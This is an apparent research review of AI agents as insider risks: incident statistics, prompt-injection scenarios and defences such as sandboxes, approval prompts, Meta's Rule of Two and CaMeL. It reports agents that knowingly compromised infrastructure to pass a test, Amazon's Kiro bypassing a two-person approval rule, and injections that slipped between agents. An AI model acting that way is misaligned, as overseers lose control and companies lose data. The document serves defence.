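These agents were trying to get a passing score, and many were willing to do something they had recognised as wrong to get it. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that they were trying to damage Hugging Face or OpenAI, so they don't fit the usual picture of a malicious insider. Their behaviour is similar to that of an employee who falsifies sales figures to meet a target.

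### How far this applies to office agents

The test differed from office work. The models were told to look for ways to exploit software, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such work and left off safeguards that it uses in its products. Agents that used an unusually large amount of reasoning did most of the damage, and the main model was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test.

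That is a large reduction, but how much misbehaviour remains depends on the starting rate. If a model misbehaved in half of all runs, a hundredfold reduction would still leave it misbehaving in one run in 200. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, also took part in the incident and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

Anthropic's incidents are limited as evidence in the same way. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

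An office agent may still face some of the same pressures. Its task may be impossible because the only person who knew the password has left, or it may take instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. It also starts with valid credentials, whereas the agents in the test had to find a way in. A company can remove one of these pressures by giving the agent an acceptable way to report that it can't finish a task. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise broken tasks and ask for clarification or stop.

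## How common and how costly are these incidents?

OpenAI let outside investigators study the attack on Hugging Face, but most companies publish nothing when an agent leaks or deletes their data. Estimates of how often this happens and what it costs therefore come mainly from surveys that security companies pay for. Two of the most quoted estimates put the annual cost of insider incidents at $19.5 million and $943 million per organisation, and neither headline figure separates incidents caused by agents from those caused by people.

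*Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by Trellix, which sells security software, that asked 600 security chiefs about the previous 12 months. The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), sponsored by DTEX, is the seventh study in a series. For the third survey, Mimecast's *The State of Human Risk 2026* (2026), the polling firm Vanson Bourne collected answers in November and December 2025.

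| Survey | Who answered | What counted as an incident | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trellix | 600 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees | An insider incident linked to an AI agent or other autonomous system | 95% of companies had at least one in a year |
| Ponemon Institute, for DTEX | 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations | An event that damaged core data, networks or systems, including outsiders' use of stolen credentials | $19.5 million a year per organisation |
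| Mimecast | 2,500 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with more than 250 employees | Exposure, loss, leak or theft of data through an insider | Six incidents a month, at an estimated $13.1 million each |

### Trellix's 95%

Trellix's 95% includes every company that had at least one insider incident linked to an AI agent in a year. An agent that sent a sales report to the wrong colleague would count as much as one that deleted the customer database, so, as Pogorelec points out, the figure doesn't show how many incidents were serious. "Linked" is also vague, since it could mean that the agent caused the incident or only that a thief used it. Of the 600 companies, 587 (98%) reported an insider incident of some kind, so almost any large company will say yes to a question this broad.

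In BCG's (2026) survey of 302 security chiefs, 89% reported attacks in which the attacker used AI, but only 35% reported a significant effect on operations or finances. The survey covers a different kind of incident, so this ratio can't be applied to Trellix's figure.

Trellix also asked what share of insider incidents had each cause. Across the 587 companies, careless or accidental actions by employees and other trusted users made up 43% on average, deliberate abuse 29%, and AI or autonomous systems 28%. These figures are a better guide than the 95% because they compare agents with people. But an average of companies' percentages can differ a lot from the share of all incidents. For example, if agents are involved in one of two incidents at one company and ten of 100 at another, the average is 30%, although agents are involved in only 11 of the 102 incidents.

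The three causes add up to 100%, but many incidents could fit two of them. If an employee carelessly connects an agent to the payroll system and the agent emails everyone's salary to a client, a security chief could reasonably blame either the employee or the agent. The chiefs may also have been guessing, since 63% said they couldn't see well enough how employees use AI tools.

### What Ponemon's $19.5 million includes

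The Ponemon study can't show how common insider incidents are, because all 354 organisations in it had experienced at least one material insider event. They averaged 25.4 incidents in a year. Negligence caused 13.8 of these, at about $747,000 each, for a total of $10.3 million, or 53% of the cost of all incidents. Another 6.3 were malicious, at about $742,000 each, and 5.3 involved stolen credentials, at about $842,000 each.

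The Ponemon Institute's $4.7 million figure is the cost of a year's malicious incidents, as its own numbers show, although the institute at one point describes it as the average cost of one incident. The error is easy to miss because the figure is close to the $4.92 million that IBM's 2025 breach report gave for a single malicious insider incident, according to Carrier Management (2026). In fact, IBM's cost per incident is more than six times Ponemon's. IBM studies data breaches, while Ponemon's definition also covers damage to networks and systems and probably includes many smaller events.

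Some of the $19.5 million is spending on security itself. Technology accounts for 30% of the cost, including licences for the software a company uses to respond, so a company that buys more of this software can appear to have higher insider costs. The average is also a poor guide to costs at most companies. Organisations with fewer than 500 staff reported $8.9 million a year, or more than $17,800 per employee, while those with over 75,000 staff reported $28.4 million, or less than $380 per employee. The figure for small organisations is surely too high for a typical small business, because all those in the study had had a serious event and most small businesses probably hadn't.

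DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) also reports that insider-risk programmes prevented an average of seven incidents a year and avoided $8.2 million in costs. That is nearly $1.2 million for each prevented incident, compared with about $766,000 for each one that happened. The programmes may stop the worst incidents, but nobody can verify the cost of an incident that didn't happen, and DTEX sells software for these programmes.

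The study is also weak evidence about agents, because its interviews ended in September 2025, before many companies had brought agents into daily work. Only 19% of organisations classified agents as equivalent to human insiders, so some may have recorded an agent's mistake as an employee's negligence, or left it out. In the Trellix survey a year later, 78% included agents and other machine identities in their definition of insider risk. Attitudes may well have changed, but the questions also differed. A company can treat agents as an insider risk without considering them equivalent to human insiders.

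### Mimecast's $943 million a year

Mimecast's two main figures, six incidents a month and $13.1 million per incident, can't describe the same events. Together they would come to $78.6 million a month, or about $943 million a year. For an organisation with 10,000 employees, that is more than $94,000 per employee a year, and the survey included organisations with only a few hundred employees.

The original report explains much of the problem. Respondents estimated what a single event "would cost their organization", so $13.1 million is the estimated cost of a hypothetical incident, while six a month is an estimate of incidents that had happened. Respondents probably had a serious data leak in mind when they estimated the cost, but may have counted every misdirected email when they estimated how often data leaks.

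Mimecast nevertheless multiplies the two figures and presents the result as "annual exposure". Its press release, *42% of Organizations Report Rise in Malicious Insider Threats Over Past Year* (2026), leaves out the word "would" and gives the $13.1 million as an estimated cost per incident. Mimecast's web page *Insider Risk Management & Data Protection* says the numbers "aren't hypothetical figures", but the $13.1 million is hypothetical.

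A few very large estimates can also raise the average well above what most organisations would pay. In Sophos' survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders, *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026), the mean cost of fixing an identity breach was $1.64 million but the median was $750,000, so at least half of the organisations paid less than half the mean.

The press release also reports that 42% of organisations saw more malicious incidents and 42% saw more negligent ones, and concludes that betrayal now rivals accidents as a concern. Those percentages count organisations that noticed a rise, not the incidents themselves. A company whose accidents rose from 20 to 22 and whose thefts rose from two to three would count in both groups, though its accidents would still be about seven times as common as its thefts.

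### Do agents outnumber employees 82 to 1?

The often repeated ratio of 82 machine identities to every human comes from CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025), a survey of 2,600 cybersecurity decision-makers. Machine identities are the accounts, keys, tokens and certificates that let software prove what it is, and a single web server may have several. Palo Alto Networks' predictions used the phrase "machines and agents", which made the ratio easy to read as a count of AI agents. CyberArk gave no separate figure for agents, but in early 2025 most of those identities almost certainly belonged to ordinary software.

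A newer survey, Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), complicates this correction. It reported 109 machine identities for every person in March and April 2026, including 79 AI agents. If that is right, agents now make up almost three-quarters of machine identities.

That is hard to believe. It would leave only 30 other machine identities per person. Unless agents already made up most of CyberArk's 82, the number of non-agent identities would have fallen sharply in a year when companies expected machine identities to double. It would also mean that a company with 1,000 employees had 79,000 agents. Yet Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026) found that organisations used an average of 12 agents in total. Salesforce worked with Vanson Bourne, the pollster that also ran the identity survey (CIO Dive, 2026). A separate survey by the software company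 Jitterbit (2026) found an average of 28 agents per business.

Different ways of counting may explain part of the gap. A company might count its customer-service assistant as one agent even if it runs as hundreds of temporary copies, each with its own identity. Respondents may also have called ordinary automation "AI agents". Other vendors' ratios vary too. Entro Security put the ratio of non-human identities to human accounts at 144 to 1 in July 2025, up from 92 to 1 a year earlier, according to SC Media's *Non-human identities vastly outpace human accounts by 144:1*.

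Even an accurate ratio would be a poor measure of insider risk, because a key that can only fetch the weather forecast and an agent that can delete the customer database each count as one identity. A company would learn more by listing the agents that can read sensitive data or change live systems.

### Public databases of agent incidents

Two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, collect press reports of harm and controversy involving AI. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used them to make the largest academic count of agent incidents so far. They searched 3,754 records from June 2026 for agents by product name, tag and title, checked the results against the original reports, and ended up with 695 incidents.

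Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include the Bing chatbot that declared its love for a journalist in 2023, which few people would call an insider incident. Other cases are much closer to one. In 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and given an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

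The count is incomplete even for incidents that reached the press. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, they missed about 230 in all. The databases also have large gaps. One has 20 entries with "agent" in the title and the other has 16, but only six incidents appear in both.

Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals live in a forest. Multiplying 20 by 16 and dividing by six suggests about 53 such incidents, compared with the 30 that the databases list between them. But the method works only if each database has the same chance of recording every incident, and both rely on incidents becoming public. If an agent leaks a salary file inside one company, the incident may have no chance of appearing in either database.

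In 336 of the 487 events in Kumar and colleagues' registry, a generative AI system took the harmful action or showed that it could. Of these, 81 (24%) had consequences for a real party. This share depends on which sources are included, so it doesn't measure how often agent failures do harm. One security blog was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Excluding that blog raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

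The registry's figures on autonomy are just as easy to misuse. Real harm occurred in 54% of the records for fully autonomous systems, compared with 8% for systems that ask a person to approve their actions. This is not strong evidence for human approval, because the group with approval included only one real attack and one accident. The rest of that group came from researchers' demonstrations and reports of vulnerabilities. The registry has too little information to analyse financial losses or agents' privileges, so it can't be used to calculate an average cost.

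Calculating a rate from any of these counts would require knowing how many agents were running and how much work they did. Ten database deletions in a year would be alarming among 1,000 agents but not among ten million.

### Breach reports and regulators' filings

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, so it gives firmer evidence of cost than a survey about imagined breaches. It puts the average cost at $4.99 million, up 12% in a year. (ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) gives the average as $6 million, which may be IBM's figure for model inversion, an attack that extracts training data from an AI model.) The report can't show how often breaches happen, because every organisation in it had one. Its headline increase of 56% in "AI-driven attacks" concerns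 criminals who use AI, for example to make deepfakes, rather than agents that companies run themselves.

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report draws on cases contributed by investigators and other organisations, so it depends less on opinion. But it divides those responsible into outsiders, insiders and business partners. If an outsider hijacked a company's agent, the report could count the case as an ordinary outside attack, and its totals would not show that an agent was involved.

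Regulatory filings cover the incidents that companies must report by law. US listed companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that they judge material to investors, and European privacy law covers breaches of personal data. An agent that sends an unreleased product design to the wrong supplier might fall under neither rule. Kumar and colleagues note that VCDB, a public database of disclosed breaches, comes with a warning that legal requirements affect which breaches it can include.

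### Layoffs and agent incidents

None of the figures above connects an organisation's layoffs with its agent incidents. Matching announced job cuts to public incidents wouldn't show whether the two are linked, because large, well-known companies attract press coverage for both. A match could also be a coincidence if the agent involved belonged to a team that lost nobody.

A useful study would follow many companies month by month. For each team, it would record who left, which agents they were responsible for, what those agents could access and what went wrong afterwards. It would also count the agents, since a company that replaces staff with agents will probably have more agent incidents simply because it has more agents. If a company goes from 10 agents and two incidents a year to 50 agents and six incidents a year, its incidents have tripled, but its annual rate has fallen from 20 per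 100 agents to 12.

Any study of layoffs and insider incidents needs to compare companies that had layoffs with similar companies that didn't, and search for incidents equally carefully at both. It should also record security spending, because falling sales can lead a company to cut both its staff and its security budget, and the smaller budget might cause the incidents.

Serious incidents are probably so rare that detecting whether layoffs make them more common would take a large, expensive study. Suppose 2% of companies have one in a normal quarter and layoffs raise that to 3%, a 50% increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 3,800 companies with layoffs and as many without.

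A large employer could study this risk without waiting for a breach by comparing agents whose owners have left with similar agents whose owners stayed. It could count how many in each group still have access they no longer use, or have sent data somewhere they shouldn't. These faults are much more common than serious incidents, so a few hundred agents might be enough. The results would show whether losing an owner makes an agent riskier at that company, but not whether layoffs in general do.

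Insurers may be in the best position to run the larger study, because they see claims from thousands of companies. They already influence security decisions. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 98% of respondents said insurance requirements had affected their spending on identity security in the past year. An insurer could ask applicants how many agents they run and whether they have recently cut staff, then compare the answers with later claims. The study would still miss incidents too small to claim for.

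## Which limits on agents' access have organisations tried, and how well do they work?

To limit the damage agents can do, companies have removed old permissions, issued credentials that expire quickly, confined agents to sandboxes and asked people to approve risky actions. Researchers have also redesigned agents so that text from untrusted sources can't control what they do. Most of the evidence on how well these measures work comes from benchmarks and from AI developers testing their own products.

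Suppose a manufacturer has an agent that reads suppliers' emails, looks up their contracts and sends replies. A purchasing manager set it up with her own permissions. She still has access from her old job in human resources, so the agent can also open salary files. It then reads an email that appears to be from a supplier but contains planted text asking for every salary file and contract it can find. With no limits in place, the agent could send them all in one reply.

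### Removing old permissions

The company can start by removing access that nobody should have kept, such as the manager's old human resources permissions. The agent then loses those permissions too, so this email can no longer expose the salary files. The agent can still send out every supplier's contract, because purchasing staff need to read those.

A clean-up removes forgotten access, but it doesn't help when the agent needs the data for its job, as Copilot, the target of the EchoLeak attack, needed its user's mail. The next reorganisation will also leave more forgotten access behind. A clean-up mainly requires staff time, since somebody has to check whether anyone still relies on a permission before removing it, and after a layoff the person who knew may have gone.

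### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Least privilege is stricter than a clean-up because it limits the agent to what its current task needs. When an email arrives, ordinary software could match the sender to a supplier's record and issue a token that opens only that supplier's folder and expires after ten minutes. Instructions planted in the email could then expose one folder instead of hundreds. The ordinary software has to choose the folder, because a model could follow a planted instruction to open a rival supplier's folder.

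That one folder may still contain something damaging, such as a buyer's note of the highest price the company would pay, which the supplier could use in negotiations.

A stolen credential is less useful if it expires quickly. The thieves who took Drift's tokens exported data for ten days. If the tokens had expired after ten minutes, the thieves would have needed a way to obtain new ones. But expiry does little to stop an agent from misusing its own valid token, because the agent can do damage before the token expires. One agent deleted a production database in nine seconds. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it may do there. The supplier agent's token should therefore let it read contracts but not change them.

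Goel tested simple limits by repeating the four scenarios in which an undefended agent had behaved unsafely, with one limit added to each.

| Limit added | Unsafe runs before | Unsafe runs after | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tools the task needs | 40% | 0% | +36 seconds |
| No secrets in the agent's environment | 100% | 0% | +23 seconds |
| Pipeline scripts checked against a policy | 100% | 0% | −208 seconds |
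| Suspicious text filtered out | 90% | 50% | +3,219 seconds |

Limits on access worked much better than the filter, which has to detect an attack to stop it. They also had few drawbacks. Checking the scripts saved time because the agent made fewer exploratory tool calls. The filter added almost 54 minutes because the agent kept retrying. The shorter tool list slightly reduced how often the agent finished its task, from seven runs out of ten to six.

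Ten runs are too few to show that a limit never fails, and real agents do more varied work than Goel's did. A company has to write rules for all of that work, and Goel notes that mistakes in the rules can create new weaknesses or block legitimate tasks.

### Sandboxes and outbound connections

A sandbox limits which files an agent's software can open and which network addresses it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox needs both. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any keys it can read, and without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

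Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. That is a good reason to use a sandbox, because an agent can work within safe boundaries without someone approving every step. But the figure doesn't show how many leaks the sandbox prevented.

Some sandboxes cover less than their users may expect. According to Anthropic, one of Claude Code's sandboxes restricts the shell commands that the agent runs, but the agent's file tools and MCP servers run outside it. A company can avoid this gap by running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine. Even then, whatever the agent can read can leak through any outbound connection that the sandbox permits, as the attack through Claude Cowork's approved address showed.

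The supplier agent needs to send data out only by email. The company can block the agent's web requests, remove images and links from its replies, and let the mail system send only to the address in the supplier's record. An attacker writing from another address would then get nothing. But if the attacker has broken into the supplier's real mailbox, the agent could still send the buyer's price note there.

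Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need network access break the isolation.

Outbound limits are harder to set for an agent that browses the web, since it may need dozens of sites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's approach. For each task, a component that doesn't read web pages decides which sites are relevant. The design has one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Google first released a version with only the second list, and planned to adjust the system to avoid blocking people unnecessarily.

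### How carefully people approve actions

Many companies rely on a person to approve anything risky. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because most of them approved a clearly dangerous command.

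The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as they went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many harmless requests stop reading new ones. The testers used a practice environment and had no project of their own to lose, so an engineer protecting a live database may do better.

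Users can also turn approval prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A company that relies on these prompts should check whether its staff can disable them.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual actions. Some probably disliked the approach rather than saw a danger, but they must have read the plans to dislike them. A company may get more careful reviews by asking for approval less often and only for larger decisions.

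Anthropic's auto mode uses a second model to decide whether to approve an agent's actions. This model reads the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for approval. In an early test, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions, usually because it wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

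In the experiment with the testers, people caught only six of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so adding human review to auto mode would have helped very little. Anthropic sells the product, so it benefits from this result, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

At the manufacturer, a purchasing clerk who reads each draft could stop a reply containing the buyer's price note, provided she recognises the number as confidential. If she approves the draft without reading it, the note goes to the attacker.

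### When the approvers have been laid off

Layoffs can weaken approval even if the rules stay the same. Suppose five clerks review 200 of the supplier agent's drafts a day, 40 each. If the company keeps only two, each has to review 100. If their attention fades as the testers' did, the second 50 will get a much weaker check than the first. Nobody has tested this on office staff after a layoff, so the size of the effect is unknown.

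The remaining clerks may also lack the knowledge to judge a draft. A clerk who has dealt with a supplier for ten years may know that it never asks about other customers' prices, but her replacement wouldn't know to be suspicious of a polite draft that answers such a question.

A company also has to decide what happens to a request when its approver has left. Holding the request until somebody takes over is safe, but a growing queue puts pressure on managers to give the agent standing permission. Before the layoff, the company could list which approvals each departing person handles and find ways to require fewer. For example, the two remaining clerks could check only the drafts that mention a price or a change of bank details, and let the agent confirm delivery dates on its own.

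The system has to enforce the approval too, or an agent with enough access can bypass it, as Amazon's Kiro did.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule about which capabilities an agent may combine. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrusted inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
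- **C:** it changes something or communicates with the outside world.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but it covers more harms because property C includes changing things as well as sending data out. An agent that reads emails from strangers and can delete contracts would break the rule even if it could not send messages.

The supplier agent has all three properties. The company could remove A by letting the agent read only emails from trusted senders, B by taking away its access to the contracts, or C by making it save drafts instead of sending emails. Meta also allows an agent to have all three if a person approves its actions or the company has another reliable check. This exception makes the rule practical but brings back approval fatigue, and Meta warns that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

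An agent can sometimes change which two properties it has during a session. For example, it could search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal files. Planted text from the web might still mislead it, but it could not send the files out.

The rule's main advantage is that developers can check a design against it before they build anything. But an agent can follow the rule and still do serious harm. The coding agent that deleted a database and its backups, for example, needed only B and C. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege. Meta's examples are hypothetical, and it gives no figures on how many attacks the rule has prevented.

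### How CaMeL separates plans from untrusted text

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent use untrusted text without letting that text change its plan. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it builds on his 2023 proposal to have one model plan and use tools while a second model, which has no tools, reads all the untrusted text.

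DeepMind's researchers found a weakness in that proposal. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. Text planted in the notes could make the second model return an attacker's address instead, so the agent would follow the same plan but send the document to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

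Suppose a clerk asks the supplier agent to tell a company called Harlow Castings when its latest order is due. A simplified plan might look like this:

```
email = latest_email(supplier="Harlow Castings")
order = ask_quarantined_model("Find the order number", email)
contract = get_contract(supplier="Harlow Castings", order=order)
send_email(to=email.sender, body=contract.delivery_date)
```

1. The planning model, which the researchers call the privileged model, receives the clerk's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole plan as a short program before anyone opens the email.
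2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it where the planning model can't read it.
3. A quarantined model with no tools reads the email and returns an order number. Planted text may make it return the wrong number, but can't add a line to the program.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and its permitted readers. Anything calculated from a value inherits its tags, so the order number counts as coming from an outsider because the email did.
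5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policies. It might send the email only if the recipient is allowed to read everything in it, and otherwise block it or ask the clerk.

With a policy like this, the agent can't email the buyer's price note to the supplier, even if an attacker controls Harlow's mailbox, because only staff may read the note. The attacker could still receive Harlow's delivery date, or get the agent to send the date for a different Harlow order. Either would be a much smaller loss than exposing every contract in the department.

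Someone has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date. This worries Willison because even experienced security people struggle with complicated permission rules. CaMeL also checks one tool call at a time, so it can't easily enforce a rule about the whole task, such as "pass every complaint to a buyer before finishing". *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the complete plan before it runs. If the plan breaks a rule, the system shows the planning model how the rule was broken so that it can write a better one.

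### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

DeepMind's researchers wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark", a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. They also wrote that prompt injection is "not fully solved".

Later tests mostly support both statements. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences against attacks that adapt after each failure. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. Two other designs that restrict an agent's actions, Progent and ROPE, reduced completed tasks by no more than seven percentage points. A company might reasonably choose one of those if its agent handles nothing very sensitive.

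CaMeL's protection depends heavily on its policies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that falsify data instead of planting instructions, and reported that 23.1% succeeded against CaMeL's normal policies but none against its strict ones.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on newer models, in systems where one agent gives work to several others. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This loss therefore seems to shrink as models improve, probably because they get better at writing a complete plan in advance.

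In a separate test with planted instructions, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that reduction came from two older models. None of the attacks worked on GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. However, the test used fixed attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that adaptive ones might succeed more often.

The few successful attacks against CaMeL all exploited messages between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted request to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinating agent both safely treated this text as data. But the coordinating agent copied it into a message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions and added sending the email to its plan.

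A company could make the same mistake by splitting the supplier agent into one agent that reads email and another that opens contracts. Each would seem to satisfy the Rule of Two, but the planted text could pass from the first to the second. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by making agents send instructions and data separately. After this change, no attack in their test succeeded, but the completion rate on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

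Google has used part of the idea in Chrome. A separate model, the "User Alignment Critic", approves or rejects each action an agent proposes. It receives a description of the action but no web content, so a malicious page can't instruct it directly. Parker says CaMeL partly inspired the design, and Google Cloud describes the same checker in its material for businesses. But Chrome's planning model still reads web pages, so planted text can influence its plan, and the protection depends on the critic rejecting any harmful actions that result. Parker gives no figures on how often it does so.

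### What companies enforce and what governments recommend

Surveys give only indirect evidence of how many companies enforce limits like these. In the SANS survey, few firms replaced machine credentials even every 90 days. Very few, then, probably use credentials that last minutes or hours, though some may do so for their agents alone. Many organisations in Baron's survey ran agents on shared service accounts, which make least privilege difficult because each account needs enough access for everything that uses it. Neither survey shows how many companies restrict outbound connections or require approval.

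Individual users often loosen the limits. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules allowed almost any command. Companies can set the default centrally instead, as Garner Health did when it turned on auto mode for all 550 employees.

Government guidance is stricter than common practice. On 1 May 2026, CISA and its partners, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. According to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), it recommends that organisations never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The guidance also advises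 organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put containing and reversing any damage ahead of efficiency, as quoted in *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*.

Taken literally, this advice would rule out the supplier agent, because it handles contracts, which are sensitive. The company could follow the advice by limiting the agent to routine questions, such as where to send an invoice, and leaving contracts to the clerks.

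NIST, the US standards agency, is preparing more detailed instructions. Its January 2026 plan lists a volume of security controls for organisations that use single agents or groups of them (NIST, 2026). The volume is part of a series that NIST expects to finish in 2027. Until then, companies deploying agents have to choose their own controls.

### Do strict limits defeat the purpose?

Many people want an agent because they can't say in advance what needs doing. A manager might tell the supplier agent to deal with whatever the suppliers ask for. CaMeL has trouble with that request because its planning model has to write the plan before the emails are read. Willison (2025) reports in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that the designs in a 2025 paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere deliberately stop agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

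These open-ended requests are also the most dangerous. When Ma and colleagues tested an older model, GPT-4o-mini, with fixed attacks and no defence, 87.5% of attacks succeeded when the user let outside text determine the agent's action. For more specific requests, the rate was 63.9% or lower. Progent and another restrictive design, DRIFT, kept the rate low on open-ended tasks partly because they often limited the agent to reading. This restriction blocks many attacks but also prevents the agent from doing what the manager asked.

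As a rough example, suppose the supplier agent gets 100 emails a day and saves a clerk five minutes on each one it handles. If CaMeL reduced the agent's completion rate by 21.6 percentage points, the benchmark average, the clerks would have 108 more minutes of work a day. With the 13.4-point reduction seen with stronger models, they would have 67 more minutes. Emails may be easier or harder than the benchmark's tasks, but a company can measure the loss on its own work and compare it with the harm from a leaked contract.

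Some limits make an agent more useful, because people can leave it alone for longer. Anthropic says auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes, although people who choose auto mode may already have been more productive. Goel's script check also made the agent faster.

The manufacturer can apply different limits to different emails. Requests for delivery dates follow a predictable pattern, so CaMeL could handle them without supervision. For an unusual request, the agent could write a draft with access only to that supplier's folder, for a clerk to check and send. If most emails are routine, the clerk will have few drafts to read and more time for each.

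## Can monitoring catch an agent incident, and who answers for it?

The manufacturer's limits on its supplier agent will sometimes fail, and someone has to notice when they do. Many companies already run software that looks for unusual employee behavior. Agents are harder to monitor this way because they often behave unusually for good reasons and only a tiny share of their actions are harmful. The record of an agent's actions also matters after an incident, when people argue about who was responsible.

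### Learning what is normal

Insider detection usually starts with a baseline, a record of someone's ordinary behaviour. For several weeks, software records when a buyer logs in, which systems she uses and how many files she opens. It then alerts the security team if she starts behaving very differently from before or from colleagues in similar jobs. In the Ponemon study, 71% of organisations rated behavioural analysis important or essential, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m*. Vendors now sell behavioural analysis for agents too. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) promotes software that learns what is normal for users, systems and agents.

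Suppose the buyer opens an average of 30 contracts a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number varies) of 5. A simple rule might flag anything more than three standard deviations above the average, so her threshold would be 45. If she copied 900 contracts in a day before resigning, the rule would flag her. The supplier agent might average 300 contracts a day with a standard deviation of 600, because it is idle on some days and checks every contract at the end of the quarter. Its threshold would be 2,100, so an attacker who hijacked it could copy the same 900 contracts in a day without triggering an alert.

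The time of day doesn't help either, since it is normal for an agent to work at 3 a.m. An agent's behaviour can also change overnight when the company switches to a new model or edits the agent's instructions. The monitoring software may then raise false alarms all week. If it adjusts quickly, it may learn to treat an attack that began that week as normal. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, adds that traditional controls also aren't enough because agents can use legitimate credentials and because they improvise.

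Delegated access also makes the employee harder to monitor. If the agent works through the buyer's account, her baseline rises to about 330 contracts a day and includes activity throughout the night. She could then steal contracts herself without standing out.

A layoff changes everyone's baseline at once. The two remaining clerks take over three colleagues' suppliers, so they open far more files than before, in folders they have never used. The person who could have explained the agent's end-of-quarter burst of activity may also have left.

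An agent with its own account and a single job is easier to monitor. The manufacturer could set a fixed rule that the supplier agent opens only folders belonging to the supplier whose email it is answering. That rule needs no baseline and still works after the model changes.

### What the log has to record

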